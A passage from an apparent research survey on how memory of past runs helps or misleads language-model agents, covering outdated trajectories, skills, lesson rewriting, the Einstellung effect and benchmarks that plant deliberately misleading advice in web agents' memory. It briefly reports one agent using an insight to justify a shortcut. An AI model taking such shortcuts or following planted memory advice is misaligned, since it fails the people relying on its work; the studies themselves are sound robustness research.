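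The recorded situations and effects made no measurable difference, since the agent did about as well when it received only the sequence of actions from the same trajectories. On the smaller model, 15 tasks succeeded only with MATE, 12 succeeded only with the bare sequence, and the other 107 had the same result with both. This is a little surprising, because an action's preconditions determine whether a planner can use it. Perhaps an agent in ALFWorld can usually observe whether those preconditions hold.

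MATE's advantage over no memory is less certain than its advantage over outdated memory. It beat no memory by 6.0 points on the larger model and by 9.0 on the smaller one, where the difference was not statistically significant. The method also needs someone who knows both action formats. MATE leaves unfamiliar actions unchanged, and it can't detect when an action's effect has changed, as with the customs hold at airport C.

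### Where full trajectories did better

Full trajectories were not harmful in themselves. When the ALFWorld memory was fresh, the 14B agent solved 79.9% of the tasks with full trajectories, compared with 76.9% with MATE and 72.4% without memory. In ScienceWorld, where the current agent had collected the memory, the corresponding figures were 38.3%, 36.9% and 25.5%.

Full trajectories had a clearer advantage in TravelPlanner, where the agent must plan an itinerary that meets a budget, dates and other requirements. In the best setting for memory, the 72B agent met every requirement in 11.3% of cases with full trajectories, 6.4% with MATE and 0.3% without memory. For these tasks, MATE kept a list of the kinds of requirement to settle, such as transport, meals and total cost, and discarded details of the old trips. A complete itinerary also shows how the choices fit together, such as when a hotel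 may be affordable only because the traveler took a cheap train.

The age of the records may also explain why two studies of the same model in the same simulator reached opposite results. Li and colleagues found that full trajectories lowered GPT-5.4-mini's success rate in ALFWorld from 78.4% to 59.7%. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* that trajectory logs raised it from 54% to 90%. Outdated commands are a likely reason for the drop, but the studies also used different prompts and memories, and the gap between their starting rates suggests that these differences affected the results too.

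### Insights across coding domains

Coding agents often encounter outdated or unsuitable commands because languages, libraries and file layouts vary between projects. *Memory Transfer Learning* tested four forms of memory from earlier runs: trajectories, workflows, summaries and insights. The summaries explained why a run had succeeded or failed, and the insights left out specific files and details. For each of six coding benchmarks, the memory contained only runs from other benchmarks. The agent received three memories per task, and a task counted as solved if any of three attempts succeeded.

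| Memory | Average of six benchmarks | Command-line tasks | Machine-learning research |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.3% | 31.5% | 66.7% |
| Trajectories | 53.4% | 27.0% | 58.3% |
| Workflows | 53.8% | 34.8% | 58.3% |
| Summaries | 54.6% | 37.1% | 66.7% |
| Insights | 56.0% | 36.0% | 75.0% |

On average, success rose with each step toward generality. Trajectories from other domains still helped slightly overall, but they made the agent worse on two benchmarks. The drop in machine-learning research may not mean much, because scores there change in steps of one-twelfth and a single task could account for it.

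A trajectory from a house-price task misled an agent that used it as a reference for its first steps. The trajectory included a call to a data-processing library with an argument that the library rejected, and the agent ended with an error. Another agent completed its task after receiving an insight from the same benchmark. The insight advised checking how the work would be evaluated and adapting to changes in the library.

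Insights are both shorter and more general than trajectories, so the comparison doesn't isolate generality. The researchers therefore also compared insights with one another, using a language model to guess the original task from each insight. They treated the 30% whose tasks were hardest to guess as more general and the 30% whose tasks were easiest to guess as more specific. On three benchmarks, agents averaged 53.4% with the more general insights and 52.3% with the more specific ones. The difference is in the expected direction but very small.

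General advice can also go wrong because it is so open to interpretation. One agent used an insight about rigorous validation to justify a shortcut. The researchers tried having a language model rewrite retrieved insights to suit the current task, but average success on three benchmarks was 60.8% with rewritten insights, compared with 63.0% with the originals and 58.4% without memory. MATE's corrections helped much more because they addressed a known mismatch, whereas a model that rewrites advice before the task begins has to guess what the agent will need several steps later.

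### Skills that fit the topic but not the task

A skill usually combines general instructions with examples, so it can both carry over unsuitable details and leave out necessary conditions. In *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful*, Dong, Gao and colleagues (2026) collected tasks that an agent failed with one skill but solved with a different skill or none. They kept the model, files and tests the same and changed only the skills available. After discarding duplicates and doubtful cases, they had 125 failures.

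| What went wrong | Failures |
|---|---|
| The agent implemented a requirement incorrectly | 46 |
| The agent left out a requirement | 36 |
| The agent put its work in the wrong place | 24 |
| The agent worked in a software environment that didn't match the test's | 13 |
| The skill's instructions took up too much of the budget | 4 |
| The skill did not apply to the task | 2 |

In one task, the agent had to build a program that answers questions from documents and lets users change several settings, including the language model's. The skill's example covered the document settings but not the model's, so the agent, which copied the example, left the model settings out. Dong and colleagues suggest that agents often treat a skill's examples and defaults as if they were the task's requirements.

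Clearly irrelevant skills caused very few of these failures, but the study's design made such failures unlikely. Dong and colleagues added public skills to the test only if their descriptions closely resembled those of the original skills, and the agent could decline to use them. The researchers were looking for failures, so the counts are not failure rates. In 87 of the 125 cases, the successful run used another skill, so those cases show only that one skill was worse than another, not that the agent would have done better with no skill.

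Overgeneral instructions also waste effort. In another 182 cases, the agent succeeded but used more time and more tokens than in the comparison run, and at least one of the two more than doubled. Excessive checking was the most common cause, with 67 cases. An instruction to run every test makes sense after a major change but not after correcting one line.

*Demystifying Agent Skills* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of recording the same sets of trajectories. A workflow memory kept a cleaned-up trace of the steps, while a skill condensed them into a standard guide. Agents succeeded in 61.9% of runs with skills, 55.9% with workflows and 59.1% with neither. The size of the advantage of skills over workflows is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.8 to 11.4 percentage points.

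A language model then classified the runs by what happened in them. Agents misapplied or ignored the guidance in 10.0% of runs with skills and 0.4% with workflows. They ran out of time in 4.4% of runs with skills and 10.6% with workflows. The long traces included failed attempts and detours that could distract the agent. Skills removed most of that material, but the agent then had to judge when the remaining advice applied.

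Writing a good skill depends on knowing which of the original runs worked. In one comparison, Jiang and colleagues made skills from three successful runs and two failed ones. An agent using Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 74.6% of a set of command-line tasks when the model writing the skills was told which runs had failed, and 40.0% when it wasn't.

### Lessons that lose their conditions

*Learning to Remember* (2026) warns that a stored procedure can lose the evidence that justified it. A workflow may have succeeded only because of a shortcut specific to one benchmark, yet the agent may store it as a general skill. This can happen the first time an agent summarizes a run, and many agents then revise their lessons repeatedly.

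Zhang, Lin and colleagues tested repeated revision with puzzles from ARC-AGI, in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples. They began with 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve without memory. The model then wrote lessons from the correct solutions, updating its memory after each puzzle. After repeated rounds, its accuracy on the same 19 puzzles fell from 100% to about 54%. When it instead wrote lessons from all the solutions at once, accuracy stayed at 100%.

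Because the test used puzzles that the model had just solved, its score could only fall. A larger test reduces this concern. On 33 puzzles, over ten runs, GPT-5.4 averaged 58.5% without memory, 55.1% after one round of lessons and 38.5% after ten. After ten rounds, it never solved 13 of the puzzles, though it had solved every one at least once in ten attempts without memory.

To find out which part of the process did the damage, Zhang and colleagues restricted what GPT-5.4 could see or change during an update.

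| How the model updated its memory | Accuracy after 400 steps |
|---|---|
| Rewrote existing lessons | 43.2% |
| Added lessons, with old ones visible but not editable | 50.0% |
| Added and deleted lessons, without editing any | 64.0% |
| Added lessons, with old ones hidden | 70.0% |
| Kept the raw trajectories | 76.6% |

Even lessons written without reference to earlier ones were less useful than the trajectories, so some information was lost in the first summary. Zhang and colleagues identify rewriting as the most damaging single step. But the influence of old lessons on new ones seems to have been at least as harmful, since preventing edits added 6.8 points and then hiding the old lessons added another 20.

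One cause was that the model grouped different experiences together and dropped the conditions that distinguished them. In ALFWorld, some tasks require the agent to move an object, and others to clean it first. Lessons from one kind of task interfered with the other. A rule such as "pick up the object and take it straight to its destination" works for the first kind but leaves the object dirty in the second. In a series of 15 ScienceWorld tasks, a memory that combined lessons from all the tasks so far accumulated overgeneral entries about five times as fast as memories built from one task at a time.

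Revision can also make lessons too specific. When the model repeatedly received puzzles from only one family, its lessons still worked on those exact puzzles but failed on simple variations. How well the lessons generalized therefore depended on the range of experience as well as on the instruction to generalize.

A single bad entry can spoil an otherwise useful memory. In a simulated online shop, one stored workflow made the agent more likely to keep clicking to the next page instead of buying the item. Removing that workflow raised the success rate.

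### Keeping conditions with a rule

Older planners had more systematic ways to decide what to leave out. CHEF's warnings and DERSNLP+EBL's censors kept the conditions that had explained a failure. PARIS, a case-based planner that Ralph Bergmann and Wolfgang Wilke described in 1995, generalized whole plans by translating them into a more abstract language rather than simply deleting details. For a new problem, it retrieved an abstract plan and worked out the concrete steps again.

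In the delivery example, flying to B, loading the parcel, flying to C and unloading it might become the single abstract step "move the parcel from B to C." If the airline withdraws the plane but a truck can make the journey, the abstract step is still useful, because the planner finds new actions to carry it out rather than relying on the old commands. However, the abstraction in PARIS was only as good as the domain model. Someone had to supply the abstract language and the rules for translating concrete situations into it, which meant deciding in advance which differences were safe to ignore.

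An agent that asks a language model for general lessons leaves that decision to the model. Lee and colleagues' WikiTrace links each lesson to the evidence behind it, so the agent can check whether the lesson applies. KEEL, the system Fan, Steenhoek and colleagues (2026) present in *Holding a Steady Course*, goes further by dividing each skill into separate claims. Each claim must cite actions in a trajectory and the checks that the resulting work passed. The skill must also state when it applies and its limitations.

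KEEL stores a new claim in memory as provisional, or as a hidden draft if its support is weaker. If the agent uses a provisional claim on a later task and the relevant checks pass, KEEL confirms the claim. If direct evidence contradicts a claim, KEEL hides it from the agent but keeps the record. A corrected version has to enter as a new claim with its own evidence.

On 166 tasks in 20 series of related work, KEEL raised Claude Opus 4.6's success rate from 44.0% to 65.7%, compared with 53.6% for the benchmark's own method for updating skills. KEEL also raised the estimated cost per task from $0.19 to $0.80. With the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, it lowered the success rate from 37.3% to 28.9%. Fan and colleagues suggest that a weaker model may struggle both to apply the extra knowledge and to analyze its runs accurately enough to produce good claims.

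Better grouping can also preserve a rule's conditions. LifeMem, a memory system by Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LifeMem*, groups trajectories by the procedure they follow, regardless of their wording, and draws a skill from each group. To decide when a group has become too varied, it scales the trajectories' embeddings to length one and measures the length of their average:

R = ‖(x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) / n‖

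R is 1 if all the embeddings point the same way, and it shrinks as they differ more and cancel out. LifeMem divides a group once it has more than 50 trajectories and R is below 0.95. Performance still depends on the order of experience. With GPT-4o-mini, it averaged 44.1 when similar tasks arrived together and 39.6 when they arrived at random. Holding back a few tasks of each kind and adding them as a batch recovered nearly half of the difference.

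### Training an agent to use retrieved records

Most of these methods change the memory and leave the language model as it is. In *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents*, Ferraz, Deffayet and colleagues (2026) instead trained models with retrieved trajectories in the prompt, so that the models could learn how to use them. They divided the tasks in ALFWorld and ScienceWorld into easy and hard types, trained on the easy types only, and tested on both. The results below are for Ministral 3-8B on the hard types, with two relevant trajectories per task.

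| Training | Retrieval during the test | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | 47.5% | 18.8% |
| Without retrieved trajectories | No | 34.4% | 15.6% |
| Without retrieved trajectories | Yes | 67.2% | 28.1% |
| With retrieved trajectories | Yes | 88.5% | 42.2% |

Training with retrieval also helped three other models, although Gemma 3-4B did not improve on the hard ScienceWorld tasks. The models had not trained on the hard tasks, but the memory contained expert runs of the same types. The results therefore show that a model can learn to follow a good precedent for an unfamiliar task, but they are weaker evidence about tasks without a good precedent.

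Ferraz and colleagues examined that situation by removing the matching records. Before any training, Ministral solved 62.8% of the hard ALFWorld tasks when it could retrieve four trajectories of hard types, but only 7.1% when the memory held only easy types. Without memory, it solved none. Unlike the outdated records in Li and colleagues' experiment, the mismatched records did no net harm, but they could not have lowered a success rate that was already zero.

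Training with retrieval made the model more robust to mismatched records in ALFWorld. Without retrieval, all 61 of its first attempts at the hard tasks failed, but giving it those attempts as memory substantially improved its second attempts. In ScienceWorld, giving the model its own attempts made it perform worse. Ferraz and colleagues suggest that the training experience there may have been too uniform, and that the easy tasks had less in common with the hard ones.

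Such training improves how the model uses the records it receives, but retrieval still determines which records it receives. Hu, Long and Wang (2026) argue in *When Continual Learning Moves to Memory* that an agent that stores experience outside the model still faces the usual difficulty of learning new tasks without losing old ones, because old and new experiences compete during retrieval from memory. An agent that can use a current record well might therefore still receive an outdated one.

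### How much detail to keep

Qiu and colleagues provide the clearest comparison between familiar and unfamiliar situations. In environments where the memory already held experience, GPT-4o-mini averaged 28.8 without memory, 37.6 with skills, 42.8 with trajectories from the same environment and 44.1 with both. Trajectories helped more than skills, probably because they showed the agent which actions the environment accepted.

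The advantage of trajectories largely disappeared on unseen tasks. In one test, the agent went from answering questions with Wikipedia to checking facts with it, a new task in a familiar environment. In the other, it had experience of similar work in retail and moved to airline customer service, which was a new environment. Synapse in the table is an older method that retrieves raw trajectories.

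| Memory | Fact-checking, GPT-4o-mini | Fact-checking, DeepSeek-V3.2 | Airline, GPT-4o-mini | Airline, DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| Synapse | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| LifeMem, skills only | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| LifeMem, skills and trajectories | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.44 |

Skills alone produced most of LifeMem's improvement. Raw trajectories hurt GPT-4o-mini on both tasks but helped DeepSeek on both, so whether unfamiliar detail hurts also depends on the model.

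These results suggest keeping detailed trajectories when the goal or starting conditions have changed but the environment and its actions are the same. They also help when the parts of a plan constrain one another, as in TravelPlanner. If only the format of the actions has changed, correcting the old commands is better than discarding the trajectory, provided someone knows the new format. When the tools or environment are new, skills and insights are safer, though the gains may be modest. In *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026), procedures learned from one user's tasks gave moderate gains on a very different user's tasks. Once the agent could update its memory, starting with the borrowed procedures worked about as well as starting with none.

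Familiarity doesn't explain every disagreement. Zhang and colleagues found that trajectory logs often matched or beat lessons in familiar environments, whereas Jiang and colleagues found that condensed skills beat detailed workflows made from the same runs. Jiang's command-line traces may have been too long and cluttered. Zhang's results also included exceptions. In AppWorld, for example, Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 74% of tasks with one lesson-writing method and at most 70% with trajectory logs.

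Both Li's and Zhang's groups recommend keeping the original trajectories even if the agent normally uses a shorter version. The agent can then return to them when a lesson fails, or write a new lesson without building on the old one.

None of these experiments isolated a change in causal rules, such as the customs hold. After such a change, the old trajectory and the rule "unload the parcel at its destination" are both wrong. But the trajectory records that the parcel used to arrive immediately after unloading, so an agent could compare that with what it now observes and discover that something has changed. The rule contains no earlier observation to compare.

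## Following a precedent after it has stopped fitting

An agent that observes a change may still follow the old plan. DERSNLP+EBL automatically abandoned a precedent once every attempt to extend it had failed, but people and language models have no such rule. Psychologists call the human version of this the *Einstellung effect*, in which a familiar solution keeps a person from finding a better one or from accepting that the familiar one doesn't work.

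### Three jars of water

The best-known demonstration comes from the psychologist Abraham Luchins, who in 1942 asked people to measure out water with three unmarked jars. Suppose jar A holds 21 units, jar B holds 127 and jar C holds 3, and the goal is 100 units. The solution is to fill B, then pour off enough to fill A once and C twice:

127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100

Luchins gave people a series of practice problems that all required this method, B − A − 2C. He then gave them test problems with an easier solution. With jars of 23, 49 and 3 and a goal of 20, the long method still works (49 − 23 − 3 − 3 = 20), but filling A and pouring off C is simpler (23 − 3 = 20). With jars of 28, 76 and 3 and a goal of 25, the long method gives 42, and only A − C works (28 − 3 = 25).

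Most people with practice kept using the long method. *On Some Factors Influencing Mechanization in Problem Solving* (Shulman, 1951) reports that college freshmen in one of Luchins's studies used it for 77% of their solutions to the first two test problems. *The mechanism of the einstellung (set) effect* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2010) notes that some practiced people declared the last kind of problem insoluble, though people without practice solved it quickly.

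Luchins believed that the amount of practice made no difference beyond the first problem. Crooks and McNeil (2009), in *Increased Practice with "Set" Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task*, tested this by giving 81 students between 0 and 40 practice problems. The students then solved two problems that allowed either method, one that required the short method, and two more that allowed either.

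| Practice problems | Missed the short method at least once on the first two | Failed the problem that required it | Missed the short method at least once on the last two |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 78% | 11% | 11% |
| 5 | 73% | 0% | 27% |
| 10 | 100% | 0% | 40% |
| 20 | 88% | 25% | 62% |
| 40 | 93% | 57% | 71% |

Of the students without practice, 5% failed the problem that required the short method, compared with 57% of those who had done 40 practice problems. The groups were small, so the percentages are rough, but the effect of practice was large and statistically significant. A single practice problem was enough to make most students overlook the shortcut, but it took much more practice before many of them failed a problem that the old method couldn't solve.

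Working on a problem that the old method could not solve helped some students switch to the short method. In the group with ten practice problems, nobody used the short method on both of the first two problems, but 60% did on the last two. The students with the most practice benefited least.

Using the long method when it still works isn't necessarily a mistake. Shulman points out that a practiced person can do the sum in a few seconds, which may be faster than looking for a shortcut. Shulman also ran an experiment with rats in which the practiced method took more effort. Ten rats learned a short path to food, and then a harness forced each one along a long zigzag path about fifty times. Once free to choose, they took the long path significantly more often than they had before the training.

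### Where chess players look

The water-jar experiments show that people stick with a familiar method, but not why. In *Why good thoughts block better ones*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008) gave chess players a position with a well-known checkmate in five moves and a less familiar one in three, and asked for the shortest. Many strong players found the five-move mate and insisted that nothing was faster. A magazine article of the same title by Bilalić and McLeod (2014) reports that players easily found the three-move mate once the familiar one was no longer possible, so they had not lacked the skill to see it.

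The players said they were searching for a faster mate, but a camera recording their eye movements showed that they kept looking at the squares that mattered for the one they already had. Bilalić and colleagues conclude that the first idea directs a player's attention toward information consistent with it and away from the rest, without the player realizing it. Someone can therefore search sincerely for an alternative and still not examine the evidence that would reveal one.

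People seem to abandon a familiar idea fairly readily when its faults are obvious. In *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, Sheridan and Reingold (2013) gave players positions in which the familiar move was either good but not the best, or a blunder. When it was good, the players who chose it kept looking at it throughout. When it was a blunder, all of the experts and most of the novices avoided it and gradually looked elsewhere. A precedent that mostly works, or that fails only several steps later, should be harder to give up.

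### Misleading advice for web agents

Chen, Bai and Yuille (2026), in *The Compliance Trap*, looked for similar behavior in language-model agents that use websites. They gave each agent a memory of about 100 words that listed what to do and what to avoid. For the task of posting a product review, the advice in the *helpful* memory was to open the product's page and click "Write a Review." The advice in the *conflicting* memory was to use the "My Reviews" section of the account dashboard and avoid the product page, where the form supposedly often failed to load. The conflicting memories were plausible and named real parts of the site, but following them led to the wrong result. For comparison, some runs used good advice for an unrelated task on the same site.

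The researchers divided an agent's use of a memory into three stages:

- *Entry*: the memory changes the agent's action.
- *Propagation*: the change carries over into later actions.
- *Recovery*: the agent gets back to a correct path.

To study these stages, the researchers varied when the agent could read the memory. In some runs, the memory was available only at the first step, which tested entry. In others, it was available at every step, which showed whether repeated exposure made the effect larger. In a third set, it was unavailable until the third step, which tested whether an agent that had already started would resist new advice.

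Each run with memory had a matching run without it, on the same task and from the same starting state. The models always chose the most probable next word, so almost any difference within a pair came from the memory. On WebArena, another language model judged whether the agent's first action followed the conflicting advice, taking into account what the agent had done first without it. Chen and colleagues then calculated the damage among the runs that complied:

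damage per compliance = average of (y⁰ − yᶜ)

Here y⁰ is 1 if the agent solved the task without memory and 0 if it didn't, and yᶜ is defined the same way for the run with the conflicting memory. The results below are for runs with the memory present at every step.

| Model | Complied at first step | Success on those tasks without memory | With conflicting memory | Drop in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
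| Gemma-4-E4B | 63% | 23.4% | 21.3% | 2.1 (−10.6 to 14.9) |
| Gemma-4-26B | 63% | 38.1% | 30.9% | 7.1 (−4.8 to 19.1) |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 69% | 26.4% | 17.0% | 9.4 (−3.8 to 22.6) |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 72% | 46.3% | 27.8% | 18.5 (3.7 to 33.3) |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 66% | 49.0% | 23.5% | 25.5 (11.8 to 39.2) |

Qwen3.5-27B followed the advice on 51 tasks. It solved 25 of them without memory and 12 with it. Gemini-3-Flash also did clearly worse with memory. For the other three models the interval includes zero, so the data are compatible with no harm.

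Chen and colleagues call this pattern a *compliance trap*. They say that models of differing ability follow bad advice about equally often and then fall to similarly low success rates, so the better models lose more. The compliance rates are close together, but the highest success rate afterwards is nearly twice the lowest.

The size of these drops also depends on how the researchers chose the tasks. They kept 77 of WebArena's 684 non-map tasks, all ones where a memory at the first step had changed the result for at least one of the two Qwen models. They acknowledge that this selection inflates the effects. It may partly explain why Qwen3.5-27B had the largest drop, but Gemini-3-Flash also did clearly worse, even though it wasn't used to select the tasks.

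Giving Qwen3.5-27B conflicting memory at every step lowered its success rate by 20.8 points across all the selected tasks, about 2.4 times as much as giving it the same memory only at the first step. Advice for an unrelated task had little effect on this model, so the extra text alone doesn't explain the drop.

Agents were also easier to mislead when they had no definite plan. On such tasks, four of the models adopted the conflicting advice 86% of the time on average, compared with 43% on tasks where they had a strong preference. Helpful advice changed their actions less often, partly because it frequently recommended what they were going to do anyway.

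### Getting back on course

When the conflicting memory was present at every step, only about 13% of each Qwen model's runs that had departed from the no-memory path later rejoined it. A separate count up to the fourteenth step gave 7% to 15%. The two Gemma models rejoined in 31% and 32% of such runs, slightly more often than after helpful advice.

Part of the problem for Qwen seems to have been that the memory stayed available after the first step. When the agents had the conflicting memory only at the first step, 22% to 23% of the runs that departed later returned. The Gemma models showed no comparable improvement.

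These figures measure a return to what the agent would have done without memory, which wasn't always right. Even the best model failed more than half of the selected tasks without help. An agent could therefore fail after rejoining its original path, or succeed by another route.

### Traps built into the page

To avoid choosing tasks by their results, Chen and colleagues also built MemTrapBench, a set of 231 web tasks that typically take 15 steps. Each task has a correct path and a tempting wrong one. In one task, the agent must send a refund to a particular destination. It should first select the destination from a menu, but there is also a prominent orange "Refund" button, and the conflicting memory contains advice to click it immediately. Claude Opus 4.7 drafted the tasks and memories, and the researchers checked them by hand.

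The next table gives the change in success, in percentage points, when the agent had a memory at every step.

| Model | Success without memory | Helpful memory | Conflicting memory | Unrelated memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 10.8% | +25.5 | −9.5 | −2.6 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 12.1% | +29.9 | −10.8 | +0.9 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 22.5% | +30.7 | −21.2 | +1.3 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 32.9% | +29.4 | −26.0 | −1.7 |

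With conflicting memory, the three open models each had a success rate of only 1.3%. Among runs that departed from the no-memory path, the drop in success was statistically clear for all four models. Helpful memory raised success by more percentage points than conflicting memory lowered it, partly because the models solved so few tasks without memory that their success rates had little room to fall.

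Some of the tasks test whether an agent responds to an explicit correction. In one, the agent must give an issue on a software project a particular label and then close it. If it clicks "Close issue" without adding the label, the site returns an error. The conflicting memory describes the label menu as optional. Without memory, Gemini-3-Flash solved 23.2% of these tasks and Qwen3.5-27B solved 25.0%, but neither solved any with the conflicting memory. These tasks are the closest parallel to the water jars because the agent receives direct evidence that the advice is wrong.

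The agents often returned to sensible actions too late. In 45% to 61% of the runs with conflicting memory, the three open models left their usual path and later rejoined it, but almost none of these runs succeeded. Correct actions may not undo an earlier mistake, such as submitting the wrong form.

MemTrapBench also shows that a memory can mislead an agent well after the first step. The conflicting memory changed the first action in fewer than 8% of these runs, because the advice usually concerned a page that the agent reached later. A check made only at the start of a task would have missed most of the problems.

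A further experiment used 32 tasks with tempting wrong options to test how the wording of bad advice affected the harm it did. Qwen3.5-27B solved 12.5% of the tasks when the conflicting memory named buttons that were on the page, and 40.6% when the memory named plausible buttons that didn't exist. Bad advice was more harmful when the agent could easily carry it out. This is a problem for a planner in a changed situation, where the familiar objects may all still be there and only their effects differ. For example, an agent can keep unloading parcels at airport C after customs has begun to hold them.

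Chen and colleagues moved the memory from the agent's standing instructions to below each page's contents. The losses it caused changed by no more than half a point, but the benefit of helpful memory fell by 4 to 16 points.

A warning worked better but had its own drawback. Luchins found that telling practiced subjects "Don't be blind" led more than half of them to use the simplest method on the remaining problems. When Chen and colleagues told Qwen3.5-27B to verify before acting, the harm from conflicting memory on MemTrapBench shrank by 17.2 points, but the gain from helpful memory also shrank by 11.0 points, because the model had become less likely to follow memory of either kind.

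The researchers got better results by withholding memory until the agent had failed once without it. On the selected WebArena tasks, Qwen3.5-27B solved 50.6% this way, compared with 41.6% when it had helpful memory from the start and 40.3% with none. This policy requires a reliable signal that the first attempt failed and a task the agent can safely attempt twice. The test used only helpful memories, so it doesn't show what would happen if the agent turned to a misleading one after failing.

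### Why a relevance threshold did not help

One precaution is to let an agent retrieve a memory only if it is relevant enough. Chen and colleagues tried this on all 684 WebArena tasks, using memories a model had generated from earlier runs.

| Model | All retrieved memories | Only memories above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | −1.9 points | −2.3 points |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +1.7 points | −1.7 points |

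Both models did worse with the stricter threshold, but neither loss was statistically significant, so the experiment shows neither a benefit nor a harm from filtering.

The likely reason is that a relevant memory can still be wrong. Advice on posting a review is highly relevant to that task even if it directs the agent to the wrong page. Raising the threshold removes memories about other subjects, which the experiments with unrelated advice suggest did little harm anyway. The locked-bridge example had the same problem, because the misleading case scored higher than the useful one.

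The larger effects came from conflicting memories that the researchers wrote to mislead, so that they could find out what an agent does once it has bad advice. In this experiment, nobody designed the memories to mislead or selected the tasks for sensitivity to memory, and average success rose or fell by only about two points. An average can conceal larger gains and losses on individual tasks, but these figures give no reason to expect a collapse whenever an agent uses memory. Chen and colleagues also tested only web agents, and the harm didn't appear consistently on a benchmark where tasks take two or three steps.

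### Research agents that keep a bad conclusion

The web agents received their bad advice from outside. An agent can also be misled by a conclusion it reached earlier in the same task, as Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Final Scores*. They gave seven models research and engineering tasks, such as speeding up a program or improving a small model's training, and allowed two to twelve hours per task. An automated test scored every version the agent saved.

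To measure the effect of experience, they stopped each run near its midpoint and continued it in two ways. In one continuation, the agent kept everything it had learned. In the other, a fresh copy of the agent received the same half-finished solution, but without the earlier conversation, notes or comments in the code. The researchers then compared the scores of the next version that each one saved:

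gain from experience = score with experience − score without it

Scores run from 0 to 1. Over 32 tasks, experience raised the average scores of six of the seven models, with gains from 0.036 for Claude Opus 4.7 to 0.145 for LongCat-2.0. Kimi-K2.7-Code's average fell by 0.013, although it did better with experience on 17 tasks and worse on only 10. Agents that remembered their earlier attempts avoided known dead ends and could reuse settings that had taken a long time to find.

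The exceptions resemble the Einstellung effect. On a task involving calculations used in cryptography, DeepSeek-V4-Pro had tried the stronger of two algorithms once, found it slow and abandoned it. The agent that remembered this stayed with the weaker algorithm. The agent without the memory tried the stronger one again, implemented it correctly and overtook the first. The original measurement was accurate for one poor implementation, but the first agent had treated it as evidence that the algorithm itself was slow.

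In another task, GLM-5.2 became *anchored* to a good but suboptimal direction, as did the chess players who had found the five-move mate. Both copies of the agent understood the main idea, but the one with experience kept refining its existing version, while the other switched to a bolder version and got a clearly better result. The experienced copy had less reason to look for alternatives because it already had a partial success worth improving.

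Lessons from other tasks could have this effect too. Claude Opus 4.7 had learned from one task that caching, or storing answers in case the same question comes up again, could save time. It then spent six rounds applying this lesson to a program that compares pairs of words. Almost every pair was new, so the program rarely found a stored answer and the lookups only slowed it down. The agent persisted even though it received a new measurement after each round.

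Li and colleagues selected these examples from their records to illustrate how experience can hurt, and they don't report how common anchoring was. The comparison also stops at the next saved version, so it doesn't show whether the anchored agent later changed direction or the fresh agent later repeated mistakes that the anchored one had learned to avoid.

Prompting an agent to reconsider may help. In a separate test, the researchers used another model to improve the software that runs the agent. One change was a reminder, after every five saved versions, to check whether progress had stalled and, if so, to try a larger change. On one task, the agent responded by rewriting its Python program in C, and its score rose from about 0.37 to 0.68. But the reminder was one of several changes, and the revised software gave no clear gain on unrelated kinds of task.

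### Whether stronger models should resist better

There are good reasons to expect a more capable planner to notice a bad precedent. In chess, a familiar but inferior solution made experts perform like players about three standard deviations less skilled, but the most expert players were the least affected. The web agents were less likely to adopt conflicting advice when they already had a plan, and a stronger model should have a plan more often. Among the research agents, Claude Opus 4.7 had the best overall results. Of the six models that benefited from their own earlier experience, it gained the least, possibly because it could find a good direction without that experience.

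The compliance rates do not support this expectation. Gemini-3-Flash and Qwen3.5-27B had the highest success rates without memory on the tasks where they complied, but they followed bad advice about as often as the weaker models. These models are trained to use the text in their prompts, and nothing in a conflicting memory marks it as wrong. To resist bad advice, a model must check it against the page, and a model that can do this may still not do it.

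The larger drops for stronger models are weaker evidence than they appear, because a model that starts with a higher success rate has more points to lose. On MemTrapBench, Gemini-3-Flash, the strongest model, lost the most points but kept the largest share of its original success rate, about a fifth. Qwen3.5-27B kept about 6%, and the two weaker models kept 11% to 12%. On WebArena, however, the two strongest models lost both the most points and the largest shares of their success. Absolute losses still matter to anyone who relies on the agent, because they represent tasks it would otherwise have completed.

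Larger models don't consistently benefit more from retrieved memories, either. On 611 WebArena tasks, ordinary retrieved memories raised the larger Qwen3.5 model's score by 1.7 points and lowered the smaller one's by 2.0. In the Gemma-3 family, the smallest model gained 1.0 point and the largest lost 3.4. How developers train a model to treat instructions and advice may matter as much as its general ability.

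How clearly the environment reveals the mistake probably matters too. In the ALFWorld experiment with outdated commands, the larger model's performance dropped far less than the smaller one's. If the simulator rejected the old commands, the larger model may have been better at working out what to type instead. Many of the traps in MemTrapBench gave no such signal, because the page accepted the wrong click. On the tasks with explicit error messages, even Gemini-3-Flash failed every time with the conflicting memory, but that memory directly contradicted the correction. Ordinary precedents seldom include advice to ignore a particular error message, so a capable agent would probably do better with most of them than on these tasks.

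## How errors build up as memory grows

DeepSeek-V4-Pro's mistaken belief that an algorithm was slow affected only one task, but an agent that saves its runs can carry such a mistake into later tasks. The agent follows a flawed precedent, saves the result as a new precedent, and retrieves that one when a similar task comes up. Each repetition can add another copy of the mistake to its memory.

A growing memory can cause problems even when everything in it is correct. Researchers encountered this problem first and dealt with it by deleting some of what the planner had learned. Designers of language-model agents now also delete flawed records.

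### When correct knowledge slows a planner

In the 1980s, Steven Minton developed PRODIGY/EBL, a planner that learned *control rules* from its own searches. A control rule selects or rejects an option during a search, which saves the planner from exploring dead ends. Minton noticed that the planner could get slower as it learned more rules, because it had to test all of them at every step. This is an example of the *utility problem*, in which knowledge a program learned to improve its performance makes it perform worse.

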